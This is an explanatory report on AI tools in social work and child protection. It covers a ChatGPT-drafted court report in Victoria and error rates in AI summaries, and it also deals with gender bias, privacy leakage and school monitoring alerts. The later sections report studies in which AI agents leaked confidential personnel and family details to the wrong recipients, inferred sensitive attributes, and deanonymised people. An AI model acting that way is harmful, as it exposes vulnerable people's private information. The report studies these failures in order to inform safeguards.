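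The worker later told the department that they had checked and edited ChatGPT's output. The team manager reviewed and approved the report, and the department submitted it to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read the report and thought its language was unusual and its risk assessment inadequate. The lawyer suspected ChatGPT had been used and raised concerns. The department arranged with the court to withdraw the report and submit a new one. OVIC concluded that the faults had not changed any decision about the child.

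The model wrongly treated the doll as a sign of good parenting. The doll was real, so this was not a simple hallucination. Reports of this kind have to cover family strengths and protective factors, and they often mention suitable toys there. The model probably produced a standard phrase for that part of the report without connecting it to what the father had done.

OVIC inferred that ChatGPT had produced the analysis of the doll. The worker had admitted using ChatGPT for the report, and OVIC thought the analysis so inappropriate that no human practitioner could reasonably have written it. Nobody can confirm the inference, because only the worker could see the prompts and ChatGPT's replies. The admission is the stronger evidence, because people also paste stock phrases into the wrong place. The department's own description of the harm allowed for poor practice as a cause, as well as ChatGPT.

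OVIC said the error arose because language models predict statistically likely words and don't reason or understand context. It said this in September 2024 about tools the worker had used a year earlier, and it accepted that significant advances could change the risk. A more capable model that received the whole report might well detect the conflict between the two passages. But no model could do so if the worker entered only a few bullet points that mentioned toys and left out what the father had done with the doll. This is a realistic possibility, since the worker said they used ChatGPT to turn bullet points into full paragraphs.

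### How far the use of ChatGPT had spread

The department then had senior staff review all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over 12 months. They found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them, about one in eight. The documents included court reports, case notes, case plans and risk assessments. The signs included American spelling, unusually sophisticated language, inaccurate information and excessive praise, such as a description of a parent's "unwavering dedication" to a child's wellbeing.

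One record described a family home in great detail, including empty pizza boxes, stained carpets and mildew on the bathroom walls. Details like these make a family look more dangerous, while praise makes it look safer. They are useful evidence of neglect if the worker saw them but false evidence if the model added them, and a reviewer can't tell which from the text alone.

The 100 cases are only suspected uses of ChatGPT. The reviewers were also looking for poor practice in the unit, and they sometimes disagreed about whether a fault came from ChatGPT or from a person. The true number could therefore be lower, but it could also be higher, because a worker who edited a draft well would have left no signs. The department judged that none of the other suspected uses could have affected the risk assessment as badly as the report about the doll. OVIC looked at nine samples and agreed.

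Nearly 900 of the department's about 7,000 employees, or almost 13%, visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The department's logs recorded the visits but not what anyone typed, so they can't show how many employees used ChatGPT for casework. In April 2024 the chief information officer emailed everyone who had visited the site to ask for examples of safe and constructive use. Only ten replied, with uses such as translation, document writing and study.

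### What the regulator ordered

OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two of the state's privacy principles. One requires reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, and the other to protect it from misuse and unauthorised disclosure. The second breach concerned the risk that staff would send case information to OpenAI. OVIC found it more likely than not that the worker had sent such information, including names, although the worker denied it.

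The department pointed to its technology policy, its online courses on privacy and security, and its human rights training. OVIC replied that staff couldn't learn how to use a new kind of tool from general material. Education sessions in May 2023 had mentioned the risks of generative AI, but only managers and leaders attended. Although the worker had broken several provisions of the technology policy, OVIC held the department responsible because it had given front-line staff no specific rules or training and had not restricted access to the tools.

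In October 2023, after the worker had drafted the report, the department issued guidance on generative AI, telling staff not to enter client information into public tools and to avoid using them for child protection queries. OVIC thought the content was broadly suitable but said guidance alone couldn't manage the risk in child protection, partly because the department had almost no way to see how staff were using the tools.

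OVIC therefore issued a compliance notice requiring the department to tell child protection staff not to use external generative AI text tools for official duties. The department also had to block 15 named products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, and regularly look for similar ones to block. A separate requirement kept these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The notice exempted AI features inside common search engines.

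The department accepted both breaches and agreed to comply, but called the case an isolated incident. It also said the investigation had not found that any staff used generative AI to write content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that the investigation had found such use. The department agreed that poorly checked output from secure, approved AI tools is a significant risk to the accuracy of records, and that risk also applies to councils in England. A council that replaces ChatGPT with an approved product may keep its data under better control, but the approved product could still make mistakes like listing the doll as a strength.

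The blocking requirements ran until 5 November 2026. The notice set no end date for the instruction to staff, so the end of the blocks doesn't by itself permit staff to use the tools. The department must still comply with both privacy principles. OVIC had said it would relax the order early only on the "highest standards of verifiable evidence". It has announced no replacement for the order on its public page about the case, which it last updated in September 2024.

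### Time saved and time spent checking

Parker writes that the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute study were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about their tools, although many worried about errors. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved only two or three minutes at a time. One could see four times as many people in a month. Others had stopped working late at night and at weekends, and some neurodivergent and disabled staff found the tools made the job far more accessible. People also said they could concentrate better in meetings when they didn't have to take notes.

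Morgan said a pilot in Dumfries and Galloway's adult protection team saved staff up to nine hours of administration a week. The council has since trained 1,100 people to use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly. Morgan also said records had become more accurate and more detailed, but he gave no count of errors before or after the change.

He could still be right. A tired social worker who writes up a visit two days later will also leave things out and may misremember who said what. Some interviewees said the tools recorded details they might otherwise have forgotten. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, might produce records at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes. To find out, researchers would have to compare both kinds of record with recordings of the same visits.

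The interviewees accepted full responsibility for what the tools produced. But their views on how reliable the tools were and what human review involved "vary significantly", according to a finding reproduced in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Some checked every line, and a few of these spent so long that they saved no time. Others took two minutes to look for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system.

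Suppose a record takes an hour to write and a tool can draft it in moments. A social worker who spends 50 minutes checking the draft saves 10 minutes, while a colleague who spends two minutes saves 58. A council that measures only the time saved would conclude that the second worker was using the tool better. The institute found that councils mostly evaluated the tools by their efficiency. One manager wanted to test whether the tools would let social workers do two home visits a day instead of one. If the council fills the saved hour with another visit, social workers lose the time they need to check the drafts.

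None of the social workers said they had missed an AI error, but some had seen such errors in their colleagues' records. They may all have missed some errors themselves, because people can't report a mistake they didn't notice.

Councils had also set different rules for the tools. Some barred them from statutory assessments, safeguarding work and decisions about mental capacity. Others allowed them in statutory work as long as the person consented and a social worker reviewed the output. Some police forces banned the tools from joint meetings with social workers and children, so a social worker might be allowed to use a tool in one meeting but not in the next.

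The study doesn't measure how often the tools make mistakes. The project plan in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* covered why councils adopted the tools, how social workers used them and how councils evaluated them. The researchers then grouped what people said into themes, according to *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Browne Jacobson. This method can show that a tool once recorded suicidal thoughts nobody had mentioned, but not whether that happens in one record in 50 or one in 50,000, because the researchers didn't compare a sample of records with the conversations behind them.

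### What researchers have measured

Researchers calculate error rates by comparing a summary with its source. The hallucination rate is the share of statements in the summary that the source does not support. The omission rate is the share of relevant facts in the source that the summary leaves out. For example, if a summary has one invented statement out of ten and leaves out four of 20 relevant facts, its hallucination rate is 10% and its omission rate is 20%. Experts have to decide which facts are relevant, and they may disagree. The rates also do not measure severity, so an invented suicidal thought counts the same as an invented middle name.

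In 2025 Elham Asgari and colleagues, some of whom worked for a company that sells clinical note-taking software, published a test of AI-written medical consultation notes in *npj Digital Medicine*. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in the notes and judged that 1.47% were hallucinated. They classed 44% of these hallucinations as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. They also judged that the notes had wrongly omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the consultation transcripts.

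At that rate, a note of 30 sentences would contain an average of 0.44 hallucinated sentences, or about one for every two notes. Reviewers can therefore expect to find errors regularly even when the rate per sentence is low. These figures may not hold for newer models released since the test, or for social work, where a home visit can involve several speakers, a television and a crying baby.

Summaries can also exaggerate. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* reports a test of how often models turned the limited findings of scientific papers into general conclusions. Summaries by older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, both from 2023, were about 2.6 times as likely as the papers' own abstracts to contain such conclusions. The figure was nine times for the newer ChatGPT-4o and 39 times for Llama 3.3. Models told to stay faithful to the source and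 avoid inaccuracies were about twice as likely to overgeneralise as models simply asked for a summary.

The same fault could easily matter in a case record, although scientific papers are very different from case notes and all these models now have successors. "Maya said that Dan shouted on Saturday" could become "Dan shouts at Maya", which turns one incident into a pattern. Newer models did worse in the test, and so did models told to be accurate, so councils have reason to doubt that upgrading the model or adding such an instruction would solve the problem.

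The best evidence of bias in care records comes from *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took the records of 617 older people from a London council and created male and female versions of them. Four language models then summarised both versions: Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, released in 2024, and BART and T5, from 2019.

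Only the person's gender differed between the two versions, so a consistent difference between the summaries must come from how the model responds to gender. A single pair could differ by chance, because a model may word the same summary differently each time. According to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*, the study therefore compared 29,616 pairs, which is an average of 48 for each person.

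Patient Safety Learning's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long term care* (2025) summarises a study in which Gemma showed the most gender differences, T5 and BART showed some, and Llama 3 showed none on any measure. Gemma mentioned physical and mental health more often for men and described their problems more directly. It used more euphemisms for women and sometimes left out details of their needs. For example, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone as having "no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, its summary said she was "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations.

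Gemma's summaries of men were generally more negative in tone, which can help men get care because councils give more help to people with more serious needs. The woman's summary might also pass a check against her notes, since she could well be able to wash and dress herself. The reviewer would have to notice that it left out her poor mobility.

Rickman measured the wording of summaries, not the decisions that followed, so the study doesn't show how many women would have received less care. It also doesn't show that councils were using Gemma. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that more than half of English councils use large language models, but the figure isn't for any particular model. According to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*, Google said Gemma was by then in its third generation, so the tested version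 was out of date when the findings appeared.

A later version may treat men and women equally, but someone would have to test it. Gemma did worse than two models that were five years older, while Llama 3, released in the same year as Gemma, showed no gender difference. A council therefore can't infer much from a model's age, and it needs results for the product and version its staff use. Llama 3's result also doesn't show that its summaries were accurate. The test would find no gender bias if a model left the same fall out of both the man's summary and the woman's.

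A narrower task can make a model's work easier to check. A social worker could ask for every mention of an injury in a family's notes, each with its exact quotation and date, instead of a summary of the family's history. She could then look up each quotation and reject any that were wrong. The model might still miss some injuries, but the council could estimate how many by having experienced staff read a sample of the files in full. In Maya's case, the list might contain the bruise on her arm and the fall at football, but the social worker would still have to find out whether the fall caused the bruise.

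## How can AI tools expose or infer sensitive information?

A list of Maya's injuries must not reach her father if it includes her mother's address, even if the list is accurate. Such information can get out in several ways, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent the others. A worker may paste it into a public chatbot, whose supplier may then keep it or train models on it. Someone may identify the person in an account even after the names are removed. A model may infer something that nobody stated. An AI assistant with access to files may send accurate information to the wrong person.

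### What happens to text in a chatbot

Social workers in England have experimented with AI, sometimes without their employer's direction, according to a report for the profession's regulator, *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* (Rothera and Macdonald, 2025). Some employers encourage it and provide guidance, others permit it without guidance, and some don't allow it in work with the public. A worker who pastes a family's history into a personal chatbot account, as the worker in Victoria probably did, immediately discloses it to the supplier, even if she doesn't use the reply.

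How a supplier uses chats depends partly on the type of account. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the setting that lets OpenAI use chats to improve ChatGPT is on by default for consumers and off for Enterprise, Business and education customers. Switching it off doesn't affect chats that OpenAI already holds. Deleting a chat may not help either, because OpenAI may already have copied an anonymised version into a dataset. Two social workers with different types of account could therefore type the same paragraph about a family into ChatGPT and expose that family to different risks.

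A supplier may store conversations even if it never trains on them, and anyone with access to the stored conversations can read them. Suppliers may also use what people type for other purposes. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use conversations with its chatbot to inform its advertising from 16 December (Roytburg, 2025, *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*). A contract that ruled out only training wouldn't prevent that use.

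### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed an account of privacy called contextual integrity. It holds that sharing information about people violates their privacy only when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect a doctor to see but not a bank's loan officer.

Whether it is proper to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, who it is about, what type of information it is and the conditions on which it is shared. Changing any one of these can make an otherwise acceptable disclosure improper.

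Suppose Maya's mother has fled Maya's father and gives her new address to the social worker. She is both the sender and the subject, the social worker is the recipient, and the condition is that the council uses the address to arrange visits and keeps it from Maya's father. An AI tool then includes the address in a draft summary for the child protection conference, and the council sends the summary to both parents. The address is still correct and its subject is the same, but the council is now the sender, Maya's father is a recipient, and the council has broken her condition.

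A reviewer has to know who will read an AI-generated summary to judge whether it is safe to share. Searching it for sensitive data isn't enough, because a health visitor may need an address that another reader shouldn't see.

She might delete the address and change the mother's name to "the mother". This would do little to protect the mother, because the father knows who the summary is about and only wants to know where she lives. He could work that out from the name of Maya's new school, or from a remark that Maya walks there past the swimming pool. The reviewer therefore has to read the draft with his knowledge in mind. Writing his version separately, starting from what he needs to know to take part in the conference, would be safer than cutting down a summary of the whole file.

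### Stories without names

Taking out names might seem more useful against strangers, who don't know the family. Recent experiments suggest that it is weak protection there too.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities. They removed the direct identifiers and gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers warn that these profiles were much easier to identify than most because the users hadn't tried to hide who they were. They also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists and judged that it had identified 9 of 33, though they couldn't fully verify the matches.

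*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested the removal of names more directly. The researchers generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, so they knew who each interview was about. The five best of their 15 model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. The researchers then masked names and similar references in a sample of interviews where models had identified the person, and at least one model still identified them in 85.3% of these interviews. When the researchers replaced identifying details with plausible false ones, average accuracy halved, though several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

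Unlike the people in both studies, most seven-year-olds haven't left much information online, so a stranger would probably find Maya harder to identify than a travel writer with a website. But a neighbour might recognise her from a single detail, and a stranger could compare the details with any newspaper report of Dan's conviction.

Software that removes names also needs testing on the records it will process. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a tool that was trained on one collection of medical notes and found only 39% of the names in another. Simpler dictionary-based tools found 97%.

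### Facts that nobody stated

Models can also infer details about a person whose identity is already known. Wen and Li describe a 2023 study in which Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer attributes such as location, occupation and income from clues scattered through a text.

Suppose a 15-year-old tells his social worker the name of a youth group he attends. The model's summary describes it as "an LGBTQ+ youth group", and his parents receive a copy. If they take this to mean that he is gay, they may have learned something he had chosen not to tell them, or formed a false belief about him. A reviewer checking for hallucinations might look up the group, find that the description is true, and leave it in.

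Assistants that keep a memory between conversations can accumulate guesses about people. In a small pilot with two invented users, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models three facts about each. After eight rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 had stored more than 120 inferred attributes. The instructions told the models to keep earlier attributes, which pushed the totals up, but two smaller models still discarded most of theirs from one round to the next. How much an assistant stores therefore depends heavily on the product. Before a council buys an assistant with a memory, it should check that staff can see and delete what the software has inferred about a family.

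### Do models respect the setting?

Researchers have built tests of whether AI models respect contextual integrity. In an early one, ConfAIde (2023), GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time. Later tests give models much more information and a wider range of recipients, so they more closely resemble work with a case file.

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each. They gave models these facts as stored memories and asked them to write to recipients such as landlords, doctors and loan officers. A fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. The researchers ran each task five times and counted the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where it should have withheld them:

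- GPT-4o: 14.8%
- GPT-5: 25.1%
- Qwen-3 32B: 69.1%

GPT-4o did best partly because its messages left so much out. They contained only 44% of the facts that the recipients needed.

With a single attempt at each task, GPT-5's leak rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. So a council learns little from trying a tool on a few letters and finding no leaks. Instructions to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, because models tended to share everything or nothing. GPT-5 was often right about the general subject but wrong about the details. When it wrote to a financial aid office, it included most of the financial facts the office needed, but also some the office didn't need. A similar error in Maya's case would be a letter to her school that explains her tiredness and also mentions her mother's depression.

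These were 2025 models writing single messages. An AI agent can search through files and send messages itself, so it has more opportunities to disclose information. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague a status update. Twelve agents leaked information in more than half the tasks, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included confidential personnel information about three employees in an update for a colleague.

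The newest models still leak sensitive information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks involving email, documents, calendars and other office software. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, leaked information in 32.5% of the tasks on the first attempt, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 94.4%. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% with one agent framework and 45.0% with another, so the software around a model also affects how often it leaks. Across all the agents, four more attempts at each task raised the share of tasks with a leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

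The agents were much better at withholding obviously secret information. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. This is a problem for safeguarding because details that look harmless can be dangerous in context, such as the time of a child's swimming lesson when her father is trying to find her.

These percentages are more useful for comparing products than the are for estimating how often a council's assistant would leak, which they can't do. Goel and Gurevych searched for situations likely to make an agent share too much, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The results also show that an agent's task completion rate is a poor guide to whether it will leak, since every agent in Guo and colleagues' test completed more than 93% of the tasks. *CI-Work* (2026), which tested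 workplace assistants, found violation rates from 15.8% to 50.9%, and models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), 18 of 19 models sent sensitive data to the wrong audience at least once.

Developers can reduce the problem with training. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that cut a small model's violations on CIMemories from about 26% to below 5%. But according to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may reveal irrelevant private details unprompted. A supplier that adapts a model for social work should therefore repeat the privacy tests afterwards.

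A simpler change also helped. Goel and Gurevych told three agents to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that person, before writing anything. Leakage fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of the tasks the agents attempted, and the agents included the necessary information more often. A council could set up its software so that staff must choose a recipient before the tool drafts a letter. The test tasks were deliberately hard, but leaking information in about one attempt in six is still far too often when that information is a survivor's address.

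### What each protection leaves open

| Protection | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approved system | Much of the need to use personal chatbot accounts | Staff who use them anyway, and disclosure to the wrong reader |
| Contract terms | Training, long storage and other reuse, if the terms forbid them | Security breaches, and everything the council itself sends out |
| Local model, run on the council's own computers | Disclosure to an outside AI supplier | Inference, the wrong reader, and identification from anything the council shares |
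| Data minimisation (giving the tool only what the task needs) | Every route, for the facts left out | Clues in the facts that remain |
| Access limits | Files that a worker or assistant has no reason to open | Misuse or misdirection of files they may open |
| Logs | Nothing in advance, though they help to trace a disclosure | The harm already done, and another sensitive record if they copy the text |

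The best way to protect the mother's address is to keep it out of the tool that drafts the father's summary, because a model that has the address may include it despite an instruction not to. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) argues for an audience boundary of this kind. The council would still have to remove other clues to her location, but a tool that receives too little information may leave out something the conference needs.

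If a council offered parents an assistant that answered questions about their child's plan, each parent would need their own. *PiSAs* (2026), which tests assistants that serve several people, counts every private detail as exposed when all the users share one agent.

Logs should record what a tool opened as well as what it wrote. When Wen and Li told models to protect privacy, correct identifications fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had found it during its search, which someone who checked only the answers would have missed.

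### Another reviewer is another reader

Human review can itself expose private information. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* explains that the contractors don't see usernames and a filter first removes details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI admitted that the filter can miss unusual identifying details and "content with personal significance in context". The contractors also receive a summary of the user's earlier chats, which may include a location. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep their conversations confidential.

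When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company didn't answer directly. It later pointed to a page saying that people may review content to improve the models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 2025 court ruling that, in the EU, the company that collects the data must tell users.

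*Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that contractors reviewing chats with Meta's AI saw real names, phone numbers and explicit photos. Meta said it limits what contractors see and has strict rules on access.

Reviewing records may prevent serious mistakes, so a council has a better reason to do it than a company refining a chatbot's tone. But a mother who tells a social worker that her partner raped her may not expect a quality team to read the transcript. If a council produces 4,000 transcripts a year and rereads one in ten, at least one more person will read each of those 400 private conversations. The council should decide the purpose of each check and show the reviewer only what it requires.

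The social worker who held the conversation can check the draft without exposing the conversation to anyone new, because she heard it all the first time. A second reviewer checking one sentence could start with that sentence and the relevant part of the transcript, and record a reason if they need to open the rest. This won't reveal omissions, which can be anywhere in the conversation. Someone has to read complete transcripts to look for those, but the council can limit this to a small sample.

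Blacking out names often makes the text useless. A reviewer who reads "[Removed] said that [removed] hit her" can't check whether a summary blames the right man. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which presents software for medical notes, recommends realistic substitute names that stay the same across a patient's notes. With "Anna said that Mark hit her", a reviewer can follow who did what without learning who they are. The paper also cites a review in which doctors found that, when software wrongly flagged text as identifying, most of the mistakes changed a note's medical meaning. Goel and Gurevych had a similar problem with an automatic filter, which cut leakage from 37.7% to 10.2% but also reduced the share of outputs with all the necessary information from 63.3% to 22.5%.

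Substitute names won't stop a reviewer from recognising a family on her own street, so the council could send its samples to staff who work in another area. The supervisor who screens Maya's referral, however, needs the real names to find the family's earlier contacts with the council, and the address to send someone there that afternoon.

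## How are automated alerts about people at risk reviewed?

The reviewer of an automated alert often starts with one sentence or picture from a child she has never met. The supervisor screening Maya's referral, by contrast, can ring the teacher back and ask about the bruise. Software raises these alerts after scanning what thousands of people write, search for or upload, and almost none of those people are in danger. The reviewer has to find the few who are, and then decide whether to contact a school, a parent or the police.

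### From a sentence to a phone call

Suppose Maya's older brother types "I can't be here if Dan comes back" into a document on his school laptop at 9 p.m.

The school's monitoring software compares the sentence with words and patterns that suggest self-harm, violence or abuse. It has the boy's text, his account name and the time, but no information about Dan. It may not raise an alert, because the sentence contains no violent word.

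When software flags a sentence, someone has to decide how urgent it is. Gaggle, an American company, monitors about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 school districts. According to *Beyond the Classroom*, an article in a Northwestern University law journal, it sorts flagged material into "violations", "questionable content" and "possible student situations". The last category covers imminent threats such as suicide.

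*‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) explains that the first person to read an alert from Gaggle, a school monitoring company, is an employee who receives a screenshot. The employee may be able to tell a diary from a school essay, but she doesn't know the pupil and can't look up the council's file on the family. Many pupils don't get even this check. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and found that only six reported having a team of human reviewers. For the other eight, the first person to read an alert may be a school administrator looking at a phone late at night.

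If the employee thinks the problem may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, by phone if the danger seems imminent. School staff know the boy and can talk to him, and they may know that the council is already working with his family.

**Contact with family or police.** In rare cases where nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the pupil. In January 2026 Gaggle announced a service in which its own counsellors phone a parent when school is closed, and school staff hear about it the next school day. A parent can reach a suicidal teenager faster than anyone else. But in this case Dan might be sitting next to the mother when her phone rings, and the counsellor would find no warning in the screenshot. Before calling, the counsellor should have to consider whether the danger may be in the home, and should have another number to call if it is.

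When the software behind Alongside, a wellbeing chatbot for schools, detects a possible risk, the chatbot first asks the pupil whether it has understood correctly. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* reports that if the pupil says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. If the pupil confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks about its severity, gives a crisis line and helps with a safety plan, while the software notifies school staff. This lets a pupil who was quoting a song clear up the mistake in seconds, but a frightened pupil can also press "no" and might then wait a day before anyone reads what they wrote.

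### Why most alerts are false

Most alerts can be wrong even when the software is accurate, because few people are in danger. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 pupils, 20 are in danger. The software detects 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,980. It therefore raises 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts are correct.

The district can change the setting. The middle row of this table shows the example above, and the detection and error rates in the other two rows are also invented.

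| Setting | Danger detected | Safe pupils flagged | Total alerts | Alerts that are right | Children missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 5% | 518 | 4% | 1 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 118 | 15% | 2 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 22 | 55% | 8 |

Under the strict setting, more than half of the alerts are right, so staff would trust them far more, but the software would miss six more children than under the middle setting.

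A human reader can remove many of the false alerts at the middle setting, but may also dismiss some correct ones. If she dismisses 80 of the 100 false alerts and 2 of the 18 correct ones, the school receives 36 alerts, of which 44% are right, and the number of missed children rises from two to four. The school never sees the two alerts she dismissed in error, so someone has to reread a sample of her dismissals to find such mistakes.

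Real systems can flag many more pupils than this example does. In the Vancouver school district in Washington state, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in one year, about 10% of enrolment. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four.

### What monitoring has done for pupils

Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) gives the company's own figures for the 2024–25 school year. Its software analysed nearly 6.9 billion items, and people reviewed more than 8.7 million of them. Those reviews led to 482,203 alerts to districts, including 26,855 emergency phone calls, so reviewers passed on about one item in 18. At a minute each, the reviews would take about 145,000 hours. Gaggle also says it helped to save 1,088 lives, but nobody outside the company can verify this figure.

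The best independent count comes from Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle sent to the school district there over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms from homework. Gaggle says trained staff review every concern before a district receives it. If they did so here, most of the incidents they passed on still looked harmless to officials who knew the pupils. The officials may have been wrong about some of those pupils, but the analysis didn't follow up on what happened to them.

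Lawrence officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling until the school calls. In another district near Seattle, a pupil who may have been a trafficking victim wrote messages on a monitored account because they knew staff would read them.

The same investigation also found harm to pupils. Vancouver accidentally gave the reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents, and at least six pupils had potentially revealed their sexuality or gender identity to school officials in the screenshots. Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after an advocate told its school board that a self-harm alert had outed a pupil to an unsupportive family. One girl in Oklahoma stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop,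 including questions about her periods.

The response to an alert can do more damage than the alert itself. In Tennessee in August 2023, police arrested a 13-year-old over an offensive joke about killing Mexicans that she had written to friends on a school account. Her parents' lawsuit says that officers strip-searched her and that her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. The state had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Such a law gives staff a strong reason to report a message even if they think it is a joke. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated it as a teachable moment.

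In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health assessment, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of these may have saved a child's life, but a lawyer quoted by Lurye says many children remember the examinations as traumatic, so not all 72 should be counted as successes.

Whether monitoring prevents deaths is still uncertain. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks in 2023. A later preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, is more encouraging. It compared youth suicide rates in 65 US counties with sustained use of Beacon, a rival product, and 1,236 counties without it. The rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021–22 the average was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after the researchers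 adjusted for population and region. They acknowledge that this is only limited evidence that Beacon caused the difference. Schools that bought Beacon and kept using it may also have hired more counsellors, for example, and the county figures would reflect both.

Counsellors may well be scarcer than alerts. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND study, says that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about what the district would pay for one extra counsellor.

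Better figures are hard to get. In February 2026, FOX 26 still couldn't establish how often alerts in local districts were false, according to its report *Houston-area districts confirm A.I. monitoring tools on student devices*. When student journalists in Lawrence requested records about the software, the district asked for almost $13,000 to process their requests. A federal judge found that the district had not acted in good faith and ordered it to pay about $113,000 of the students' legal costs, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026). The district has since replaced Gaggle with another product, so the Associated Press's count may not apply to its current alerts.

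Reports from people appear much more reliable than automated alerts, although the available figures can't be compared directly. Colorado runs a tip line for concerns about pupils and classed 97.7% of its 2025–26 reports as valid, 1.6% as false and 0.7% as misuse, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *February Report 2026* (2026). A tipster usually has a reason to worry about a particular child, which software scanning every pupil lacks. However, Colorado counted any report that wasn't false or misuse as valid, whereas the Lawrence officials asked whether there was a real problem.

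### Images of child sexual abuse

Online platforms look for abuse images in two ways, and a human reader contributes something different to each.

One method is to search for known files. A platform computes a short code, called a hash, from each upload and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already identified as abuse. EPIC, an American privacy group, distinguishes file hashing, which finds only exact copies, from image hashing, which also finds slightly altered ones. An exact match is very reliable evidence that two files are the same, but if the person who classified the original made a mistake, the software will repeat it for every copy.

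The second way is to use a model that estimates whether a new image shows abuse. This can find victims no one has identified, but the model has to judge a picture by its contents. A photograph of a toddler in the bath may look much the same whether a parent took it for the family album or an abuser took it to sell. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, says automated reporting has caught parents who photographed their child in the bath, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). A human reviewer can reject an obvious error, such as a photograph of a doll, but may still be unable to tell from the picture alone who took it and why.

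In Lawrence, staff couldn't always see the image that had triggered an alert. When Gaggle flagged a photography class's work for nudity, it automatically deleted the photographs from the pupils' school accounts, and the school called the pupils to the principal's office. Those who had kept copies on their own devices could show that it was a false alarm. Bloomberg Law reports that an assistant principal allegedly questioned pupils over assignments that the software had flagged as child pornography. A judge dismissed the claims against school officials, partly because the pupils couldn't show that the questioning was clearly unlawful. Their case against the district was ongoing in July 2026. A monitoring tool that blocks a suspect image should at least preserve a copy for the authorised reviewer.

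In the United States, whether a person has looked at a file also affects whether police need a warrant to view it. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Under the private search exception, if a company's employee has already opened a file, police can generally view what the employee saw without getting a warrant.

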